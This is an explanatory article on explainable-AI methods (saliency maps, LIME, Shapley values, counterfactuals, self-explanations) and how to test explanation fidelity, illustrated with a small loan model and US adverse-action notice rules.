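# Misleading explanations of AI models and how to test explanation fidelity

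## What explanation methods tell you about a model

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research that tries to help people understand what AI models do. A model here is a function that takes in a set of values called features (the pixels of a photograph, the words of a message, the entries on a loan application) and returns an output, such as a label, a score or a decision. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts the function's internal numbers, often millions or billions of them, until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. The resulting model can be very accurate even if its makers can't say why a particular input led to a particular output.

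An explanation method produces a human-readable answer to that question, such as a heat map over an image, a list of scores, a sentence about what would have changed the result, or a paragraph of reasons. Any such answer is a claim about the model, and it can be wrong. An explanation's fidelity is how accurately it describes the model's behaviour. Even an accurate explanation can mislead, because a score of 0.5 or a red patch on a heat map has a narrow technical meaning that depends on the calculation behind it, and most readers never see that calculation.

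### Why the explanation comes after the model

Some models need no separate explanation. For example, a reader can follow a short decision tree from top to bottom. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) notes that a simple model is its own best explanation. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls using such models ante-hoc explanation and contrasts it with post-hoc explanation, which explains a trained model without changing it.

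Post-hoc methods exist mostly because the most accurate models on large datasets are often hard for even experts to understand. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) add that a method that treats the model as a black box works on any model, including future ones, and lets a practitioner compare several candidates with the same tool. The drawback is that the explanation is separate from the model and much simpler, so it can misrepresent the model. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that only a complete description of the model could be completely faithful to it.

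*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts the people who read these explanations into developers, operators, validators and subjects. At a bank, the developer is the engineer who debugs the credit model, the operator is the loan officer who acts on its output, the validator is the auditor who checks it for discrimination, and the subject is the applicant. The engineer may know little about lending, the loan officer little about machine learning, and the applicant little about either. In practice, engineers are heavy users of explanations. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, an interview study of how organisations use these tools, found that engineers mainly use them for debugging and model development, according to the summary in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026).

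An applicant instead wants to know why the decision went this way, whether it was fair, and what could change it (Zhong, 2026, *GFGE*). European law does not settle which kind of explanation the applicant should get because, as Zhong notes, the transparency requirements in the General Data Protection Regulation and the EU AI Act vary with the use case and do not prescribe one kind for every output.

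Explanations also differ in how much of the model they cover. A local explanation covers one output, such as the decision to refuse one applicant, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour across its inputs. Dhar and colleagues match local explanations to operators and subjects, who care about the case at hand, and global ones to developers and validators. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature can matter a great deal globally but not at all in a given case, or the other way round, so neither kind of explanation can replace the other.

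### A loan model small enough to check by hand

Suppose a model decides loan applications, each of which includes three yes-or-no features: late payments (A), high debt (B) and a postcode flag (C). The model outputs 1, meaning refusal, if the applicant has late payments, high debt or both, and 0 otherwise. It never uses the postcode flag.

One applicant has all three features, and the model refuses the loan. Many methods also need a baseline input, a set of reference values that stand in for absent features. Here the baseline has none of the three features, so the model outputs 0 for it.

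A bank would not need an explanation method for a rule this short, but its shortness makes it a good test case because anyone can compare a method's output with what the model does.

### Removing one feature at a time

The most direct way to find out whether a feature mattered is to take it away and see whether the output moves. The result is a feature attribution, a score for each feature's contribution to one output. (A rationale is the same idea without the numbers, a bare list of the features that supposedly drove the output.)

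Most models cannot run with a gap in the input, so methods that remove features have to simulate a feature's absence. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, examined 26 of these methods and found that they differ in three choices. The first is how to simulate the absence, for instance by inserting a neutral value, averaging over values from the data, or training a new model without the feature. The second is what to measure, such as one prediction or the model's error over a dataset. The third is how to condense the measurements into a score for each feature.

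The simplest version replaces each of the loan model's features in turn with its baseline value and records the change in the output. The output stays at 1 without late payments, because the applicant still has high debt, and it stays at 1 without high debt, because the late payments remain. Replacing the postcode flag makes no difference either, so all three features score 0.

Those zeros are correct, because removing any single feature leaves the decision unchanged. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network with almost exactly this structure to show how removal methods can underestimate a feature's importance. The network's output rises with the sum of two inputs and levels off at 1. When both inputs are on, switching off either one leaves the output at 1, even though the two together fully account for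 it.

### Gradients and saliency maps

Removing a photograph's pixels one by one would take too much computation, but gradients offer a shortcut. The gradient of an output with respect to a feature is how fast the output changes when the feature changes slightly. For a neural network, a single backward pass computes the gradient for every feature.

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took a network trained on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes and computed the gradient of one class's score, such as "dog", with respect to each pixel. They dropped the signs, kept the largest value across the three colour channels, and drew the results as an image called a saliency map. A small change to a bright pixel would change the class score a lot.

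A gradient measures sensitivity at one point. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a bright pixel as one the network is "looking at", which is a natural reading but looser than the mathematics supports. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues, a network's output levels off once the sum of its two inputs passes 1. The gradient for both inputs is then zero, so a saliency map would leave them dark even though they produced the output.

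Later methods use the gradient differently. Grad-CAM works on a late layer of an image network, where each channel is a coarse grid that responds to some visual pattern. It averages the gradient over each channel to get that channel's weight, adds up the weighted channels, and keeps only the positive part. The resulting heat map is blurrier than a saliency map but usually more specific to the class. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input. On the levelled-off network, the gradient is 1 for the first half of that line and 0 for the rest, so each input scores 1/2 instead of 0, but someone has to choose the baseline.

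### LIME's local surrogate

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which approximates a model near one input with a simpler model.

1. Describe the input as a list of parts that are present or absent, such as the words of an email or patches of an image.
2. Generate many variants of the input by deleting random selections of parts, and run the model on each.
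3. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few non-zero coefficients to the weighted results, and report those coefficients as the explanation.

LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L measures the mismatch between g and the original model f over the variants, weighted by each variant's closeness π, and Ω penalises the complexity of g.

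LIME became popular through examples like the classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of the held-out posts, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that its accuracy did not reveal.

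Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge, however, that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The loan model is an example. Suppose LIME tries all eight combinations of the three features and multiplies a variant's weight by a factor w for each feature missing from it. The fitted coefficients for late payments and high debt are then both w/(1 + w), and the coefficient for the postcode flag is 0. If w is 1/4, the scores are 0.2, 0.2 and 0. Changing w changes what counts as "near", and so changes the first two scores even though the model stays the same. A smaller w, which means a tighter neighbourhood, moves them towards 0, the score that one-at-a-time removal gives, and a w near 1 moves them towards 1/2.

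### Shapley values and SHAP

One-at-a-time removal misses the effect of late payments because high debt is enough to produce the same output without them. The Shapley value addresses this by testing each feature with every possible combination of the others, from none to all. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953, in cooperative game theory, as a fair way to divide a joint payoff among players. In XAI, the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff.

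Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The right-hand bracket is the change in output when i joins S. The left-hand bracket is a weight with a simple reading: if the features arrive in random order, it is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. The Shapley value is therefore a feature's average effect on the output over all orders of arrival.

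For the loan model, we start from the baseline and add the applicant's features one by one. The output changes from 0 to 1 as soon as we add either late payments or high debt, and then stays at 1. Late payments come before high debt in half of the six possible orders, so each of these two features gets a score of 1/2. The postcode flag never changes the output, so it gets 0. The scores add up to 1, the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline's.

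Shapley values are appealing partly because they add up in this way. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes v gets zero, and the scores for a sum of games are the sums of the scores for each game. Lundberg and Lee brought several existing methods, including LIME, into one framework and proved a similar uniqueness result for it. They called their version SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Calculating the scores exactly takes 2ⁿ evaluations of v, which Sarpong and Commey (2026) regard as generally infeasible beyond about 20 features in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Software therefore usually relies on sampling or takes advantage of the model's structure.

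However, the uniqueness result holds for a given v, and somebody has to choose v. The calculation above filled in absent features from a baseline. Lundberg and Lee instead defined v(S) for SHAP as the model's average output over all cases that share the applicant's values for the features in S. This definition treats absent features as unknown, and the known features may carry information about them.

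That changes the scores a good deal. Suppose that in the bank's records the postcode flag is present exactly when late payments are, while late payments and high debt are independent and each present in half of applicants. Before any feature is known, the average output is 3/4, since only a quarter of applicants have neither problem. Learning that this applicant has late payments raises the average to 1, and so does learning about the high debt. Learning about the postcode flag has the same effect, because everyone with the flag in these records has late payments. The first feature learned is therefore credited with the full increase of 1/4, and the other two with nothing. Each feature comes first in a third of the orders, so each scores 1/12.

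The postcode flag gets the same score as the two features that determine the model's output, even though the model never uses it. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) object to giving unused features non-zero scores. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. Shapley values based on conditional averages were non-zero for the other seven as well, while baseline Shapley values for those seven were zero. An auditor checking whether a model ignores a sensitive feature could wrongly conclude from the conditional scores that the model uses it.

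The scores also depend on which features the analyst includes. If the analyst leaves out the postcode flag, which duplicates late payments, the scores for late payments and high debt rise to 1/8 each, although the model and the applicant have not changed. The new score for late payments matches neither its old score nor the 1/6 that it and the postcode flag had together. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the same effect for duplicate features in general.

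Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that whether to use conditional averages depends on the purpose. A biologist who uses a model to find genes linked to a drug response wants credit to spread across correlated genes, because the model may have picked one of them more or less arbitrarily. An applicant refused a loan wants to know about that bank's model. For the second case, the researchers trained a linear default-risk model on data from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features twice, once by scores from conditional averages and once by scores that break the correlations between features, then reset the features to their average values in order of rank. The predicted risk fell much faster with the second ranking. This was close to guaranteed for a linear model, because the second kind of score equals the change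 in prediction when a feature is reset, so the experiment illustrates the argument more than it tests it. The argument seems right to the extent that the reader's purpose is known.

Lundberg and Lee's definition is hard to compute, so they also proposed a shortcut that treats the features as independent. According to *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for the conditional version, the shortcut is still widely used because it is much simpler to compute, even though it can mislead when features depend strongly on one another. On the bank's records, it would again give the postcode flag 0. Two charts labelled "SHAP" may therefore use different definitions of an absent feature.

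### Counterfactual explanations

Scores are not much use to someone who has been refused a loan and wants to get one. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people what would have changed the outcome. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is told that £45,000 would have secured the loan. The method searches for the smallest change to the input that yields the desired output, with all other features held constant. Wachter and colleagues wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a different result next time, without explaining the model's internal logic.

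For the loan model, the counterfactual is that the applicant would have got the loan with neither late payments nor high debt. Changing only one of these is not enough, and the postcode flag can stay as it is.

Someone must also decide what counts as the "smallest" change, such as how to compare £1,000 of income with a year of age. A bigger change that a person can make may be more useful than a smaller one that nobody can, so Wachter and colleagues suggest that several different counterfactuals will often help people more than the single closest one.

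### Explanations in the model's own words

A self-explanation is a language model's written account of why it gave an answer, and a chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) studies both, along with explanations that highlight input words. Sun notes that written explanations can draw on more than the input text and are easier for people to follow.

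Self-explanations also differ from the methods above in how they are produced. A Shapley value is calculated from the model's outputs with a formula, so anyone can recompute it. A self-explanation is more output from the same model, and nothing in how it is produced guarantees that it matches the computation behind the answer. If a language model had handled the loan application, it might have written that it refused because of the late payments. That explanation would be equally plausible whether or not the late payments had affected the decision. Sun warns that such explanations can be readable and persuasive but still not match the model's decision process.

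### Features inside the network

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are used to interpret what happens inside a network. As a language model processes a word, each layer produces a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. An SAE is a second network that learns to break the list into a few patterns from a large dictionary and rebuild the list from them. Its training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises using many patterns at once. Researchers then read the texts on which a pattern is most active and give it a name, such as "legal language".

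The literature also calls these patterns features, which is confusing because they are parts of the model's internal activity, not its input. Dhar and colleagues class SAEs as global and mechanistic, meaning that they concern internal structure across many inputs, and consider them best suited to developers. An SAE would add nothing for the loan model, which has no internal structure worth splitting up. In a large network, an SAE can find concepts that no list of input features contains, but the name given to each pattern is a researcher's hypothesis.

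### Four accounts of one refusal

Here are the four calculations for the refused applicant side by side.

| Calculation | Late payments (A) | High debt (B) | Postcode flag (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values, baseline input | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | must change | must change | can stay |
| Shapley values, conditional averages | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

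Sarpong and Commey get a similar result from a simple model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Integrated gradients splits the credit equally if the baseline is (0, 0) and gives all of it to the second input if the baseline is (1, 0). They call this "disagreement without error" because the arithmetic is correct in both cases.

Every row of the table is correct, but someone who saw only one row, with no account of the method, could easily misunderstand the model. From the top row, they could reasonably conclude that nothing in the file affected the decision. The baseline Shapley values divide the refusal equally between two problems, which might suggest that clearing the debt would get the applicant halfway to a loan, when on its own it would make no difference. The counterfactual shows that both problems must go, but a reader could take it to mean that the bank refuses only people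 who have both. The bottom row could suggest that the bank holds the applicant's postcode against them as much as their debts.

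## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

An explanation can be calculated correctly and still give the reader a false picture of the model, as in the refused loan example, so judging it requires another standard. The usual one is fidelity, also called faithfulness or correctness. But there are many tests of fidelity, and two of them can give opposite results for the same explanation.

### Fidelity and plausibility

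Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's fidelity from its plausibility. They call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. They give the example of a text generator trained on explanations written by people to produce a paragraph accompanying a model's decision. The generator learns to write like a person explaining something, but nothing in its training ties the paragraph to how the model decided. A judge who relied on such a paragraph to understand why a model predicted that a defendant would reoffend might weigh reasons the model never used. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation.

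Explanations of the loan model show both mismatches. "The applicant lives in an area with many defaults" is a plausible reason for a refusal, but it is false because the model ignores the postcode flag. Removing one feature at a time gives accurate scores of 0, 0 and 0, but most loan officers would assume the software had broken.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, measured both properties on seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that supported the right answer. They compared several ways of scoring words, including LIME and attention weights, which are numbers inside a network that set how much each word counts. Attention agreed with the human markings better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets, but deleting LIME's top-ranked words reduced the model's confidence more than deleting attention's on all seven. On movie reviews, attention scored 0.42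 for agreement with people and LIME 0.28, while the average drop in confidence was 0.13 for attention and 0.19 for LIME.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of fidelity should not involve human judgement. If people could tell whether an explanation was faithful, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with the right answers does not test fidelity either, because a faithful explanation of a mistake has to reflect the mistake. Their argument works for models that nobody understands, but not for a model like the loan model, whose rule is known in advance.

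Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating fidelity as all or nothing. An explanation simpler than its model leaves something out, so it will always fail on some input. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input. A method might be faithful enough for explaining a model that classifies film reviews but too unreliable for one that answers questions.

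### Stability, completeness and usefulness

Explanations can have other virtues that are easy to confuse with fidelity. One is stability under small changes to the input. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure it by the largest change in the explanation Φ over all inputs y within a small distance r of the original input x:

max-sensitivity = max ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r.

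Low values are desirable, since it is hard to trust a method that gives two nearly identical applicants very different explanations. But an explanation that never changes gets the lowest possible value, as Yeh and colleagues point out. A bank could send every applicant the scores 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which would be wrong for anyone with neither late payments nor high debt. A faithful explanation also sometimes has to change abruptly. If a model refuses everyone who earns less than £20,000, it treats incomes of £19,999 and £20,001 differently, and an accurate explanation will reflect that.

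A feature attribution is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. Baseline Shapley values are complete. An attribution that gives the postcode flag a score of 1 and the other two features 0 is also complete, although it is entirely wrong about the loan model. The one-at-a-time scores are not complete, because they add up to 0 instead of 1, yet each correctly gives the effect of removing one feature.

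An explanation can also help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would find the content words more convincing, so they would accept more of the right answers and do better at their task, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's decisions. A faithful explanation can also fail to help. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict a simulated classifier's decisions from highlighted stretches of a graph. Even when the highlighting was fully correct, only some participants did much better than chance.

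### A claim definite enough to check

To check whether an explanation is accurate, we have to know what it claims, and the common formats don't specify this. Suppose the bank gives the applicant "late payments" as the reason for the refusal. The applicant could take this to mean that the bank would have granted the loan without the late payments, which is false because the high debt would still have led to a refusal. The applicant could also take it to mean that the late payments were enough for a refusal by themselves, which is true.

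Scores are even more ambiguous than bare reasons. A reader can treat them as predictions of how much the output would change without each feature, as a ranking of the features, or as a way to pick out the few that mattered. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) states that feature attributions often measure local sensitivity, which may differ from the effect of the change people care about. For example, the calculation behind a saliency map of a dog does not support conclusions about what would happen if the dog were absent.

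### Three formulas

Researchers make the claim definite by writing a formula. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two for rationales. Let f(x) be the model's score for its original output, such as the probability of the class it chose, and let R be the features that the rationale names. Then

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x with R removed).

A faithful rationale should have a low sufficiency score, because the features it names should be enough to support the output. (The name is confusing, since a lower score means a more sufficient rationale.) The rationale should also have a high comprehensiveness score, because the model should be less confident in its output without those features.

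The rationale "late payments" for the refused applicant is sufficient but not comprehensive. We set any feature we remove to its baseline value. If we keep only the late payments, the model still outputs 1, so sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, the best possible result. If we remove the late payments, the model still outputs 1 because of the high debt, so comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst possible result unless removing the rationale raises the output.

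If the model instead refuses only applicants who have both late payments and high debt, late payments alone no longer produce a refusal. Sufficiency therefore rises to 1, and the rationale now fails that test. Removing the late payments reverses the decision, so comprehensiveness is also 1, and the rationale now passes that test.

Naming both problems, as in "late payments and high debt", gives perfect scores on both formulas, with sufficiency 0 and comprehensiveness 1. The scores are the same under either rule, so an applicant cannot learn from them whether fixing one problem would be enough. Adding the postcode flag does not worsen the scores either. A rationale that names every feature always has a sufficiency of 0, and removing it leaves nothing to support the output. Comparisons are therefore only fair between rationales of similar length. DeYoung and colleagues set the length to that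 of the average human rationale for each dataset, or averaged over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Baer and colleagues note that perturbation tests of this kind measure a blend of correctness, compactness and completeness.

For scores, Yeh and colleagues proposed infidelity, the average squared error of the changes that the scores predict:

infidelity = E[ ( I·φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )² ].

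Here φ is the list of scores, I is a random change to the input, and E is the average over those changes. The product I·φ is the change in output that the scores predict, and the term in square brackets is the actual change. For our applicant, removing a feature means lowering it from 1 to 0, so the predicted change is the sum of the removed features' scores. Lower infidelity is better.

The result depends heavily on which changes we try. The table compares three sets of scores from the previous section when we remove one feature at a time, choosing each equally often, and when we remove all three at once.

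| Scores for late payments, high debt, postcode | Infidelity, one removed at a time | Infidelity, all removed at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 (one-at-a-time removal) | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 (Shapley, baseline input) | 1/6 | 0 |
| 1/12, 1/12, 1/12 (Shapley, conditional averages) | 1/144 | 9/16 |

The zeros score best of the three in one column and worst in the other. The conditional averages give credit to a feature that the model never uses, but they still beat the baseline Shapley values on single removals because their scores are all close to 0. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that many existing methods are optimal for some choice of I. For example, the gradient is optimal for very small changes to one feature, and Shapley values are optimal for a particular distribution over subsets of features. An infidelity score therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the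 changes used to compute it.

### How tests of fidelity differ

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that every test of this kind involves three choices:

- **Comparisons:** which altered inputs to set against the original.
- **Assessment rule:** what counts as a good response from the model on each comparison.
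- **Aggregation rule:** how to combine the assessments into one number.

For infidelity, the comparisons come from the distribution of I, the assessment is the negative squared error, and the aggregation is an average. Comprehensiveness has only one comparison, the input with the named features removed, and its assessment is the drop in score.

Shanklin and colleagues rebuilt eight published criteria in this way, and required each reconstruction to rank every pair of explanations exactly as the original does. The criteria fall into three families. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation test whether the scores match observed changes in the output. Faithfulness correlation does this by correlating the summed scores of random groups of features with the drop in output from replacing each group. Comprehensiveness and two related criteria disturb the features that the explanation ranks highest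 and check for a large effect on the output. Sufficiency and two related criteria keep or restore those features, or disturb all the others, and check whether the output is maintained. The framework excludes tests that alter or retrain the model.

Criteria from different families can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. To prove this, Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four yes-or-no features. Its score is 20 when all four are present, and removing one feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Adding a feature never lowers the score, so the result does not depend on an erratic model. They then compared three explanations, using the two highest-scoring features of each as the rationale when measuring sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

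| Scores for the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one criterion. The explanation in the top row exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but it comes last on the other two criteria. This happens because the first feature's contribution depends on which other features are present. It adds 12 points when the other three are present, but the first two features alone give a score of only 1. The example shows that such reversals can happen, but not how common they are in practice.

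### An incomplete requirement

Shanklin and colleagues reject the view that the tests in the table are noisy measurements of the same thing, and I's choice in the earlier table hints at why. Each formula defines a different quantity, and the numbers are exact, so better measurement would not make them agree. Unlike the reversals in the table, some disputes are about measurement, such as how best to approximate a set of comparisons that everyone accepts.

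Another response is that researchers have rival concepts of fidelity, as people do of fairness. Some might hold that an explanation must match the model's internal computation, and others that it must identify features whose removal changes the output. Shanklin and colleagues think that the eight criteria share one concept of fidelity, because they all judge an explanation by the model's scores on the original input and on altered ones.

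On one view, fidelity is a single requirement that is incompletely specified. Everyone agrees that an explanation should make accurate claims about the model's behaviour, but this does not settle what the explanation claims, which alternatives the claim covers, or how strictly it must hold. Each test is built on different answers to these questions. For example, if a loan refusal is explained by "late payments", this can mean that the refusal depended on them or that they were enough for it. A tester has to choose one meaning before testing the explanation.

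The case against measurement error is convincing, but the case against rival concepts is weaker because Shanklin and colleagues admit only tests that judge explanations by the model's outputs. This excludes any test that examines internal computation, so it is unsurprising that the remaining tests share a standard. Two programs for the loan decision could give the same output for every possible applicant but run their checks in a different order. One checks for late payments, refuses at once if it finds them, and otherwise checks the debt. The other checks the debt first. No test based on outputs can tell them apart. Yet for an applicant with both problems, "the late payments triggered the refusal" is true of the first program and false of the second. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, which refers to the model's reasoning process, seems to cover that difference, while a definition in terms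 of outputs does not.

Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to feature attributions and rationales, where it holds up well. Researchers still disagree about which concept of faithfulness applies to a language model's account of its own reasoning, or to a name for a pattern inside a network.

If they are right, evaluators should identify the claim people will rely on when they use an explanation and choose a test that checks that claim, rather than look for one correct test. Shanklin and colleagues try this approach in a setting where the law requires accurate reasons.

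### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to send an adverse action notice that gives the applicant specific reasons or explains that the applicant can ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the notice rules, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender uses a scoring system, it may name only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

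The rules are less demanding about detail. They set no fixed number of reasons, although the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The rules also do not require a particular method of selecting reasons. One acceptable method picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Another uses the average for all applicants.

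Notices have two main purposes, according to Shanklin and colleagues. Having to state their reasons should make it harder for lenders to discriminate, and learning where they fell short should help applicants improve their record or correct errors in it. In April 2026, the CFPB amended Regulation B to remove the "effects test", which concerned practices that harm a protected group without intent to discriminate, according to *12 CFR Part 1002*. The change took effect on 21 July, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The amendment kept the duty to give reasons, which was aimed mainly at deliberate discrimination.

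### How one bank's procedure picks the reasons

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) describe a procedure they developed at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it.

1. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
2. Convert the predicted probabilities of default for the applicant and the reference into log-odds, and take the difference.
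3. Divide the difference among the features with baseline Shapley values, using the reference as the baseline.
4. Treat closely related features as one factor, and report the factors with the largest shares.

One demonstration used simulated data for 50,000 customers and a model that declines anyone whose probability of default exceeds 25%. The reference profile, set at the 75th percentile of each feature, had a 1.6% probability of default, while one declined applicant had a 29.4% probability. The age of the credit history accounted for 59.4% of the difference and recent credit inquiries for 36.2%, so those are the two reasons to report for the decline.

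Grouping related features can change the notice. For a second applicant, with a probability of 85.8%, the top two single features were the number of accounts at least 30 days overdue and the total amount overdue. A two-reason notice based on single features would have listed the same problem twice. The top two factors were overdue debt and the age of the credit history once the overdue measures were combined.

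Shanklin and colleagues show that this selection is equivalent to a test of fidelity. The test repeatedly replaces a random group of the applicant's factors with the reference's values. Each time, it records the drop in log-odds and the fraction of the notice's named factors that were in the group. If the groups are drawn using a particular weighting from Shapley's formula, the bank's procedure would pick the notice for which these two numbers are most highly correlated. The choices of reference profile and Shapley weighting then need justification.

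Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference profile close to the passing score. A notice should explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and applicants need to know where they missed the standard. The first of the CFPB's example methods also uses applicants near the passing score, but the second does not, so the legal support is only partial. Nair and colleagues allow for such a reference, but their demonstration uses a much safer one. The declined applicant was only 0.22 above the cut-off in log-odds, while the procedure divided up the full difference of 3.24 between that applicant and the reference. About 93% of that difference was therefore the gap between a barely acceptable applicant and a very safe one.

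Even among references near the cut-off, the choice of comparison group can change which factor appears largest. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53% of their available revolving credit. The delinquency was the largest factor when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. With the same model and applicant record, revolving credit use became the largest factor when the comparison group was passing applicants with more similar delinquency histories, who used 27% of their credit on average.

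The Shapley weighting is harder to justify. It divides a joint effect among the factors that produce it, which avoids counting the effect several times but can hide the most useful factor to correct. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use raise the log-odds by 4, but only together. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The two interacting factors each get a Shapley value of 2, so a notice that lists two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the credit use figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

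Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would work for that example but fail for others. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of penalties that apply if either of two factors is bad, as in the loan model, where neither factor would appear in the notice. They conclude that the setting gives good reason to use a reference near the passing score but does not determine how to treat joint effects. They leave the assessment and aggregation rules for later work.

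The legal rules narrow the options for the loan model. Shapley values from conditional averages would give the postcode flag as much weight as the other two features, but a lender may not give a reason that played no part in the scoring. A notice that named only the late payments would pass the sufficiency test but omit the high debt, which has an equal claim to be a principal reason. The natural notice lists both. It would be identical if the bank refused only applicants who had both problems, because the lender need not explain how the factors combine. Clearing the debt would get the applicant the loan under that rule, but not under the bank's actual one.

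## How explanations lead people to misunderstand a model

An explanation can mislead people about a model in two ways. It may be wrong about the model, or it may be accurate but over-interpreted, meaning that readers take it to show more than it does.

An explanation can mislead people because it is wrong or because they misread it. Suppose the bank's software gives the postcode flag as the reason for the refusal. An applicant who believes this may think that moving house would help, but the model never uses the flag. Now suppose the software instead reports the baseline Shapley values, which correctly give this applicant's late payments and high debt 1/2 each. A loan officer who takes 1/2 to be the weight of high debt in general will expect an output of 1/2 for the next applicant, who has high debt and no other problem. But the model refuses that applicant outright, and the Shapley value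 of high debt in that case is 1.

### Asking people to predict the model

Researchers often test what someone has understood about a model by asking them to predict its output, which is called forward simulation. As *CoAX* (2026) describes it, a participant looks at the features of a case, with or without an explanation, and estimates what the model will predict. The right answer is the model's actual prediction, even if that prediction is wrong. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) adds counterfactual simulation, in which the participant changes a feature to get a different output.

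The loan officer above would fail a forward simulation test on the applicant who has only high debt. In a counterfactual simulation test, the officer might have to say which entries in the first applicant's file would need to change for the model to approve the loan. Neither test measures whether people make better decisions with the model's help, but *CoAX* treats understanding the model's predictions as a prerequisite for working well with it.

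Forward simulation can go wrong if the explanation gives away the answer. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical heat map that only encodes the model's prediction. Participants could read off every answer without learning anything about how the model works. Colin and colleagues avoided this by showing explanations while participants were learning and hiding them during the test. Another solution is to design explanations that don't reveal the output.

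### When the explanation is wrong

Baer and colleagues took the second approach in their experiment with highlighted graphs. They generated 200-point line graphs, each containing either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) 30 points wide. The rest of the line varied randomly and had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed to know where to look. A heat map marked the location but did not reveal whether to expect a peak or a valley.

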